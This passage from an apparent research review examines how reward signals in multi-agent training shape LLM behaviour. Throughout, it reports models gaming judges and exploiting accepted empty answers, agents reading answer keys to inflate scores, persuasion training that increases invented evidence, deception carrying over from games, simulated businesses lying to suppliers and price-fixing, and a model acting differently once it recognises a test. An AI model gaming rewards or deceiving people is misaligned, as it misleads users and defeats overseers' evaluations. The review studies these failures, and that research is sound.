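Others think careful design can keep the bias small. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing a single reward model with a team of specialist evaluators. If careful design does keep the bias small, quality should level off near what an answer key would achieve and stay there. Supporters of this view can add that most real work has no answer key.

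Both sides expect good results early in training, so only long experiments that measure quality separately from the reward can distinguish between their views. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, accuracy fell late in training with a judge alone but held up when a critic helped the judge.

### Judges that reward surface features

Wang and colleagues deliberately added a bias to the scoring. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to follow instructions or answer health questions, and a larger Qwen model graded each answer against a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the score if the answer had a certain surface feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They used the score without this bonus to measure quality.

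In six of eight experiments, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total score climbed while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between updates 68 and 478, so a developer who stopped after 60 updates would have seen no problem in any of the runs. The model tended to learn to collect the bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared in good answers, probably because training for quality also made the feature more common.

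Separate tests confirmed the damage. On health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On instruction following, the equivalent scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. The damage did not show on Arena-Hard, where another model compares answers in pairs. There, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, above the 8.5 of the model trained without a bonus.

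A planted bonus of half a point is easier to exploit than most natural biases. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore studied flaws that real judges already have. Their judges compare an answer with a reference solution, yet some accept nearly empty answers, such as a lone punctuation mark. Training can exploit such a flaw only if the model sometimes writes that kind of answer, so Lyu and colleagues calculate:

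exposure = attempts per update × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose a model makes 256 attempts per update. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and is wrongly accepted by the judge 60% of the time receives about 3.1 false rewards per update. One that appears in 1% and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time receives about 2.3, so the first should spread sooner. Models exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure, meaning the most expected false rewards per update, spread first in all 12, while the pattern with the highest acceptance rate spread first in only six.

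Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how easily models could exploit a judge. On difficult problems, models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted one of the empty patterns on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. A third judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it in six runs. This gives some support to the view that a well-built judge can resist exploitation, at least by known tricks.

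All the exploitation happened on difficult problems. A worthless answer gets an advantage of about +2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only about +0.5 if it is one of six accepted.

These experiments do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary training. The original model wrote one of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to write them more often. Without that step, no exploitation appeared within 300 updates.

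### Mistakes that spread to new questions

A judge's mistakes can also harm a model that hasn't found a way to fool the judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach models with 7 to 8 billion weights to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The models earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Yue and Vance then recalculated the reward on new questions using the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

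At its usual threshold, a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, so the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance also tried a strict threshold, at which the judge accepted only 35%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions, with the share of capitals of former states that it knew before training but refused to name afterwards:

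| Source of the reward | PopQA | TriviaQA | NQ-open | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | 78.8 | 61.1 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 81.0 | 59.8 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 84.2 | 80.5 | 65.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 81.7 | 78.4 | 61.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, strict threshold | 69.0 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 98% |
| The model's own vote | 82.9 | 80.5 | 60.9 | 11% |

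Under the strict judge, Llama stopped naming even Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire. In training, it had given only twelve correct answers about former states, and the judge had rejected eleven of them. The model could still produce the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the ones it had refused to name.

The judge's wrong approvals did less harm than its wrong rejections, because the model mostly memorised each approval for a single question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Consistent mistakes about a recognisable kind of question are more dangerous than scattered ones, and they are hard to notice. Models trained with random rejections withheld about as many known answers overall as those trained with consistent rejections, but they did not stop answering whole categories of questions.

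A preference for a style also spreads easily from judge to model. Zhang's survey lists message padding, where agents write longer messages to collect partial credit from a judge, as a common failure in teams. The survey gives no measurements, but Yue and Vance found that judges that favoured long answers made models write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested this. The extra length was not always padding. With one such judge, Llama's answers to NQ-open questions doubled in length, and a third of the answers that had been wrong became right.

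Zhang also warns that a judge from the same model family as the agents may drift with them until its scores are meaningless, but the survey cites no experiment that measures this. A judge with frozen weights cannot drift, although agents can still learn to suit its preferences. In Yue and Vance's tests, the Qwen model lost more known capitals under the strict Qwen judge than under any other judge. Llama did too, so the result doesn't suggest that sharing a family made the damage worse.

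### When agreement replaces accuracy

A vote among a model's own answers is especially easy to exploit, because the model can raise its reward by giving the same answer more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for an idealised version of training on such votes, that the model ends up always giving its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Experiments show that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make its answers more consistent without a matching gain in accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on competition mathematics, rewarding answers that matched either an answer key or the most common answer among the model's own attempts. Agreement between attempts rose much faster with the majority-vote reward, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement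 Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and harder problems. Almost every majority answer was wrong from the start. The model's attempts came to agree nearly 100% of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Voting can still give mostly correct rewards at first, even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7 and eight attempts include two 9s, one 7 and five other answers, all different. The vote picks 9, so three attempts get the wrong reward, but the other five correctly get nothing. *TRUER* (2026) calls this a "lucky hit". Later, all eight attempts may answer 9. Every reward is then wrong, and because the rewards are identical, GRPO has no signal that could correct the mistake.

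The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this early improvement and later collapse, and notes that methods for stabilising the vote still tie the reward to the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the majority answer is wrong much more often as problems get harder. It proposes giving more weight to answers that a tool has verified, which brings in evidence from outside the model.

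The own-vote row in the table above comes from a safer version. Yue and Vance took the vote once, before training, from 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 answers matched, the shared answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The model could not change this key by becoming more consistent, and none of the 18 runs collapsed. Across two models and three sets of questions, the results averaged 0.2 points below those from training with the real answer key. A penalty for moving too far from the original model may also have helped.

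### Fixed checks can fail too

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* includes a good example counter to its own argument. Its agents repeatedly revised their instructions to improve a test score, and some found the answer key in their working environment. Their reported scores reached 100% on all six sets of tests, while runs that didn't use the key scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The check compared answers correctly, but the agents should not have had access to the key.

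An answer key can also be wrong about which answers are correct. The NQ-open key accepted only answers that matched a short list, and it rejected 37–39% of the answers that a closer audit counted as right. Llama trained with this key ended up slightly worse than before training, while Llama trained with Sonnet as the judge improved by about 4 points. In four of six Qwen runs with the key, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. Sonnet also did the audit, so the audit may favour models trained with Sonnet as the judge, but people agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on 93% of the answers they checked.

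This counts against the strong claim that only fixed checks work, because a good judge can be more accurate than a crude check. But the judge's advantage here came on short factual questions that a strong model can often answer on its own.

### Judging work that is hard to check

Research proposals are a much harder test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model had written the proposals, and researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

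The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Better general ability has therefore not led to reliable judgement of this kind, even on pairs where the experts had a clear preference.

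A judge that is right 60% of the time could still provide a useful reward if its mistakes were random, because better proposals would win more often than worse ones. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that the mistakes are not random. When both proposals answered the same prompt, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. An agent trained on those verdicts might learn to write neat answers to the prompt instead of planning better research. Nobody has yet run that experiment.

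### Which defences have evidence behind them?

One defence is to make a verified result outweigh everything else in the reward. SEPO limits how much the agents' opinions can affect the reward, so that a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one. Fan and colleagues' experiments with Agent-RRM provide controlled evidence that a judge with a small weight can improve on an answer check alone. But when an agent fails a problem on every attempt, the judge still determines what it learns. These problems are mostly difficult, and Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on difficult problems. Judges were the only source of reward in their experiments, so nobody knows how much a verified result would have helped.

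Developers can also train the judge on better evidence. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to assess translations of mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The reward came from agreement with experts' verdicts on 4,000 translations, although Zhang describes the training signal as Lean's own check. Lean can confirm that a translation is valid code but not that it states the original problem.

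On 50 problems, 38% of first translations were faithful to the original. This rose to 54% when the translator retried until its code passed Lean's check, and to 84% when the code also had to satisfy the trained judge. People checked all the results, so this is good evidence that the judge works as a filter. Peng and colleagues did not train the translator against the judge, which would be a harder test. Even retrying gives wrong translations more chances to be accepted. Their best judge accepted 14.4% of wrong translations on a separate test. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of ten wrong translations 79% of the time.

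Mixing model families helps in some cases but not in others. In Co-RL, partners that disagreed more also gained more from each other's votes. But when Yue and Vance combined five judges from different developers, the majority vote still made the two models refuse to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. Of the correct PopQA answers that one judge rejected, at least two of three others also rejected 76–88%. Developers should measure this overlap before relying on a panel, even when its judges come from different companies.

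Updating the judge during training can close a loophole once someone finds it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four runs by blocking one pattern with a fixed rule, and the models then exploited another. In three of the runs, the researchers' exposure scores had predicted which pattern the models would exploit next, so developers can look for such weaknesses in advance. Prover-verifier training, described earlier, repeats the process automatically but needs an answer key. *TRUER* warns that if the judge instead learns from the model's own majority answers, it may also learn the wrong answer when the majority is wrong.

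Human checks can be very effective if they cover the right verdicts. In one experiment, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's verdicts at a milder threshold and changed only those on the twelve former-state capitals. Llama refused 90% of the known capitals on new questions when all twelve verdicts were rejections, and 5% when all were acceptances. But a random check of 50 of the 750 training questions would include fewer than one of those twelve on average.

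A small sample can also give false confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that developers adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, developers run the judge on answers that the model gives consistently or that people have confirmed, and count its rejections separately for each kind of question.

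## Does rewarding competition teach agents to deceive?

An agent rewarded for each sale gets the reward whether the buyer believed a true claim or a false one. If false claims sell better, training makes them more common. Critics of competitive rewards expect this to happen often, and they expect agents that learn to mislead opponents to mislead users too.

Defenders reply that developers can keep games separate from a model's ordinary work, and can reward cooperation as easily as winning. They think what the agents learn depends on which outcomes developers reward. Both sides can cite experiments, mostly with small models.

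### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The models were instructed to stay truthful. They wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing a simulated audience of 20 people with different life stories.

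In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. The audience's choice acts as a reward because it determines what the model learns from, although neither method is reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o then looked for false or harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. These are the results for text feedback, where the gain is the number of points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%:

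| Task | Model | Gain | False claims, before and after | Other harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% (populism) |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% (populism) |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% (unsafe encouragement) |
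| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% (unsafe encouragement) |

Across both training methods, false or harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Many of the false claims were small. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's best-known figures are relative increases, which can make the changes sound larger than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. In the model with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The election figures similarly combine a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen.

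El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With text feedback, the average gains were larger on all three tasks. Across both methods, however, harmful content increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons, so models can learn to win more often without always becoming less honest. Misleading sales claims and populism still rose consistently, while election disinformation did not change on average.

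Real people also chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But they were only choosing between descriptions, while customers who received the wrong product could complain or stop buying, which would make false claims less profitable. El and Zou also measured the harms against untrained models, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

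### A prosecutor that invents evidence

The closest follow-up tested persuasion with reinforcement learning. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had Qwen models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. This makes invented evidence fairly easy to identify. The reward was:

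reward = juror's final belief in guilt − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

With a sceptical juror whose belief started at 0.1, training increased Qwen3 4B's average gain in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86, and its invented claims from about one per game to more than six. Invented claims also became more common in two tasks that were not in the training, persuading someone to view a house and giving nutrition advice, where Qwen3 8B made more than twice as many as before training. This is good evidence that deception can spread, but only to other tasks that involve persuasion.

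The models did not always seem to know that their claims were false. When Wei and colleagues asked the models about claims the models had invented, those that had trained for longer were more likely to call the claims true. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before.

Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the reward did not require lying. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misleading or coercive tactic that a prosecutor used. The sceptical juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so using three types would cancel out even the largest possible gain. The penalty cut the number of these tactic types used per game by more than half, but the increase in belief grew by only about a quarter during training, compared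 with three quarters or more without a penalty. Imitating clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini before training with the penalty gave a better balance between persuading the juror and avoiding these tactics. Without a penalty, instructions and clean examples had little lasting effect.

This supports the defenders' claim that the payoff matters, but it also shows that rewarding honest persuasion is harder than rewarding success, because it requires detecting dishonesty. The same Qwen model did this during training and in the final tests, so the prosecutors may have learned tactics that it missed. The penalty counted each type of tactic only once per game, so after one invented claim, further ones added no penalty. Misleading tactics fell less than coercive ones.

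Competition can also lead agents to deceive without any training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other deceived in more than 84% of cases by default. Permission to deceive made GPT-5 more deceptive but did not help it win. A profit reward does not necessarily teach agents to lie. The seller in *Learning to Sell* (2026) learned to find out how much buyers valued different products and match each product to a buyer who wanted it, although this result concerns profit, not honesty.

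### Does lying in games spread to other tasks?

Hidden-role games such as Werewolves are a harder case for the defenders because the rules reward deception directly. He and colleagues tested whether their game-trained Qwen3 4B became less honest as an assistant. They used 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which the assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling:

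| Training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation of winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Plus 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Plus 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning made outright lies less common, but partial lies (concealing the problem or giving an evasive answer) replaced them. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

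The same shift happened in the games. Players on the hidden team made fewer statements that they knew to be false, but the share of their speeches accusing someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 40% after 240 updates. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, while an accusation is harder to disprove. The model seems to have carried over a tendency to deceive in ways that are hard to catch.

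These results are evidence against the simple prediction that playing a liar's role makes a model lie more often everywhere. The fully trained model was still truthful more often than the original model. But a developer who counted only outright lies would wrongly conclude that the games had made it much more honest. He and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on games without deception, so the results do not show whether the hidden roles caused the shift.

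### Greed in social dilemmas

Agents can exploit each other without lying. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on three repeated two-player games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In another, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently, without talking to each other.

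The third game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round, the players get different hands (rock, paper or scissors), and each sees only its own. There are ten coins to split, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

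The players earn the most in total if they reveal their hands honestly and the one who values the coins more takes them all. One player then earns 100 points and the other 0, an average of 50 each over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

With individual payoffs, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) cites a similar result from 1996, in which simple learning programs ended up always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for everything. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partners asked for everything regardless of the message.

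Lying appeared when the opponent was easier to fool. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it seemed to have the winning hand. GPT-OSS-120B acted on this claim and requested fewer coins. During training, GPT-OSS-120B's earnings fell while the smaller model's rose. This supports the critics, since a deployed agent may meet many trusting models and people.

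### Rewarding welfare, reciprocity or a moral rule

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' payoffs, and others with a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes account of how a partner responds. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual payoffs with individual payoffs | 27.5 | 27.5 |
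| Summed payoffs with summed payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed payoffs with individual payoffs | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with individual payoffs | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on summed payoffs produced almost perfect cooperation, but the resulting agents were easy to exploit. A developer who controls every agent can accept this weakness, but it is probably unacceptable if the agents will deal with other companies' agents.

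Rewarding agents for their combined gain does not always reward honesty either. Suppose a seller values a faulty laptop at $150 and a buyer would value it at $200 if they knew about the fault. An honest sale at $180 gains the seller $30 and the buyer $20. If the seller hides the fault and charges $280, the seller gains $130 and the buyer loses $80. The total gain is $50 in both cases, so a summed reward would not discourage the lie. It would do so only if the lie reduced the total, for example by causing the sale of a laptop worth less to the buyer than to the seller.

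Advantage Alignment changes the advantage that each agent learns from. Leaving out the discount that gives recent rounds more weight, the formula is:

adjusted advantage = own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

Suppose β is 1 and a generous move has an advantage of −0.1 for the agent and +0.4 for its partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +0.5, the adjusted advantage is −0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so training encourages the move. If they add up to −0.5, the adjusted advantage is −0.3, and training discourages it. The agent learns to cooperate while it is doing well and to stop when a partner exploits it.

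The trained agents lost only a little to greedy opponents. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. The method is not yet reliable, since two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which competing companies might not share.

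A moral rule can also supply the payoff. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses *homo moralis*, an economic model of a person who cares partly about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the public goods game from the first section, a player who puts more than half the weight on this moral consideration would contribute, because one player gains as much by keeping the money as each player loses if everyone keeps it. The researchers calculated the model's best choices in a prisoner's dilemma and fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate them, rather than using this payoff as a reward.

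*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for following a chosen moral theory. Training the model to follow moral duties raised its score for doing so on unfamiliar dilemmas from 0.207 to 0.657. Training it to follow virtue ethics was less successful. The dilemmas did not involve an opponent, so the results do not show whether the model would keep following the rules in repeated games against greedy players.

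### Using several agents to make a model safer

Developers can also reward agents for making each other safer. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one agent to answer users and another to give feedback. The answering agent earned 1 if a judge found its answer safe and not needlessly cautious, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent earned:

reward = α × improvement × correct label + λ × correct label + γ × valid format

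The improvement is the answer's reward after feedback minus its reward before. The label is the feedback agent's judgment of whether the original answer was unsafe, needlessly cautious or fine, and it counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not. The agent gives no feedback on answers it labels as fine.

Both agents started as Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests:

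| Method | Unsafe answers to attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One trained model with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two untrained agents | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two agents trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| The same, but feedback earns the final answer's reward | 8.4% | 6.7% |

The safety filter blocked more unsafe answers but also more harmless ones, while the trained pair did better on both measures. Rewarding improvement made the answers safer than rewarding the final result, which also gives the feedback agent credit when the original answer was already good. When Zhang and colleagues froze the answering agent instead of training it, refusals of harmless requests rose from 7.6% to 14.2%.

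The formula never penalises feedback that makes a good answer worse. The agent gives feedback on a good answer only if it has mislabelled that answer, and the wrong label multiplies the negative improvement by zero. The separate reward for correct labels discouraged such mistakes in the first stage of training, but Zhang and colleagues removed it in the second. The trained agent still gave feedback on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, down from 42.6% before training.

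Wen, He and colleagues used competition directly in *MAGIC* (2026). They trained an attacker to disguise harmful requests and a defender to refuse them while still answering harmless ones. They trained one agent while freezing the other, then switched. Another model, Qwen3Guard, judged the answers. The attacker's reward was the negative of the defender's, plus a term for correct formatting.

The defender became much better at refusing harmful requests, and its general abilities changed little in most tests. Competition helped it tell disguised harmful requests from unusual but harmless ones. A model trained without an attacker answered 49.6% of the unusual harmless requests, compared with 91.6% for one trained against a frozen attacker and 96.8% for one trained with the full method. The full method let more attacks through on one test than either alternative, so its advantage was a better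 balance between safety and helpfulness.

Wen and colleagues also prove that a defender that earns the highest possible reward against every attack will always give a safe answer. Unsafe answers earn a negative reward, and the defender can always avoid one by refusing. However, real training does not produce a perfect defender, and the proof assumes that Qwen3Guard's verdicts are correct.

*MAGIC* shows how a developer might contain deception. The attacker learns to deceive, but it has its own weights, so the developer can release the defender alone. Many of the game-trained models in this report lack this protection because one model learns to play both the liar and the player trying to catch the liar.

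### An experiment that could separate the two sides

A useful experiment would train copies of one model on the same negotiations, with the same opponents and number of updates, and change only the reward. One group would be rewarded for its own profit, a second for the total profit of both sides, and a third for its own profit minus a penalty for false statements. A fourth would receive rewards shuffled between attempts, to measure the effects of training itself. Some opponents should be trusting, and others should check claims and remember past lies.

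The researchers would then give every copy ordinary tasks with no opponent, such as reporting failed software tests or summarising a document with embarrassing findings. They should compare the answers with the records and count omissions as well as false statements. They should not use the training judge in this test.

If the critics are right, the copies trained on their own profit should mislead users more often than those trained on shuffled rewards, and the gap should grow with further training. If the defenders are right, any extra deception should stay within the negotiations, or changing the payoff should remove it. Repeating the experiment with separate weights for the negotiator and the assistant would test whether developers can contain the deception even if it spreads when the two share weights.

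## How the same signals are used to evaluate agents

The program or judge that supplies rewards during training can also evaluate agents outside training, where its scores measure performance but are not used to update the model.

Researchers often tell an untrained agent in its prompt what it will earn rewards for, such as profit or votes. This third use is easy to mistake for training, but the stated incentive is only text in the prompt. It does not change the model's weights, and the agent usually receives nothing when it succeeds.

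### What a stated incentive can show

If researchers change only the promised payoff and the agent behaves differently, the change in wording caused the difference. Differences between models given the same promise must come at least partly from something else. Neither finding can be used to predict what a model would do after training on that payoff. In the sorting task, the prompt described a shared reward, but training rewarded agents individually, and they increasingly stopped sending messages despite the prompt.

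Behaviour under a stated incentive is also weak evidence of a disposition (a tendency that carries over to other situations), because the model may realise that it is being tested. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and came 12th. Its caution may reflect distrust of the test rather than how it would run a real shop.

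Recognising a simulation does not always make models behave better. The trade summary *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that models chose deceptive strategies even though they knew the business was simulated.

### Profit among rival businesses

In Vending-Bench Arena, the models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances from four such games and from six solo runs per model:

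| Model | Arena | Alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |

The score is the model's account balance in the simulation. A high balance shows that a model can keep buying, pricing and restocking for a simulated year against these rivals, but not whether it earned the money honestly. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It falsely told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

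A high score did not require lying. GPT-6 Astra made the most money when playing alone, $15,515, and Andon Labs found that it never lied. Conduct also changed between versions of the same model. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 thought about colluding around thirty times but decided against it each time. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when playing alone, so it would look like a worse model if judged only by profit.

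Simulated profit may also be a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs choose their own business ideas and compete for real profit. Several of the listed shops had lost money and made no more than four sales. One that sells funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503.

### Survival of a common resource

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues used GovSim to test whether agents that depend on the same supply can limit their use of it, which a market score does not show. Five agents fish the same lake, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to a limit of 100 tons. The simulation's rules determine the main score, which is how often the fish last a year.

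If each agent takes 10 tons of fish a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the agents want to catch. The best model in the original tests kept the fish stock from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs, but those models are now far out of date.

A high survival rate means that the group's total catch was sustainable, but it does not measure whether the agents shared fairly. The lake survives equally well whether all five agents take 10 tons each or one takes 30 and the other four take 5 each.

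### Tasks with shared information

*TeamGym* tests whether agents can combine facts they hold separately. Its tasks come from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each task, the researchers find a minimal set of facts that is enough to reach the right decision. In a payroll tax problem, for example, one agent might hold the fact that a worker named George received $5,012.

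Eight models attempted tasks from 12 collections under three conditions. Depending on the task, the score came from a reference answer, a judge or software tests. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in longer documents.

A high score is good evidence that the important facts reached the deciding agent, but a low score does not show what went wrong. In one set of tax problems, some agents held none of the necessary facts but had documents to read, and the team succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages and regenerated only the final decision, success rose to 68.9%. The team had shared enough information to succeed, but the extra messages had made the decision worse.

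### Judge-scored teamwork

A judge can also rate teamwork. MultiAgentBench, a 2025 test of cooperation and competition, scores agents on the task and uses a language model to rate how well they plan and communicate. Its original rankings are out of date, since GPT-4o mini had the highest average task score.

A high teamwork score shows only that the judge rated the way the agents worked highly, so it could mislead about the quality of their decisions. In *TeamGym*, the coordinator contacted every agent and received a reply from each in 20 of 26 problems about company mergers before training, and in all 26 afterward. A judge of teamwork would probably have recorded an improvement, but the score for the final decisions rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

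Naming specific failures makes a judge's verdict easier to check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes MAST, a taxonomy that sorts 1,642 records of agent teams into 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of the result. A language model assigned labels here too, so the counts may share the weaknesses of other judges, but a person can look up the step where a failure supposedly occurred.

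### Win rates and Elo ratings

The rules of a game determine who won, so evaluators can measure a win rate without a judge. In Grabner (2026), *Multi-agent LLM coordination in a Pokémon 2v2 environment*, two copies of Qwen3.8 27B fought as partners against a scripted bot. They won 64% of battles when they could talk freely, 52% when each could send one message and 42% when they could not talk. A single model controlling both Pokémon won 54%.

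An Elo rating, originally a measure of chess players' strength, turns such results into a scale. It predicts a player's expected score, in which a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−0.25) = 0.64. After each game, the player's rating changes by a fixed number K times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If K is 32, this player gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a loss, because a win was more likely.

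These are the free-talking team's win rates against three opponents, with the rating lead that each implies:

| Opponent | Win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Team of 2-billion-weight models | 96% | 552 |
| Team of 9-billion-weight models | 74% | 182 |
| Scripted bot | 64% | 100 |

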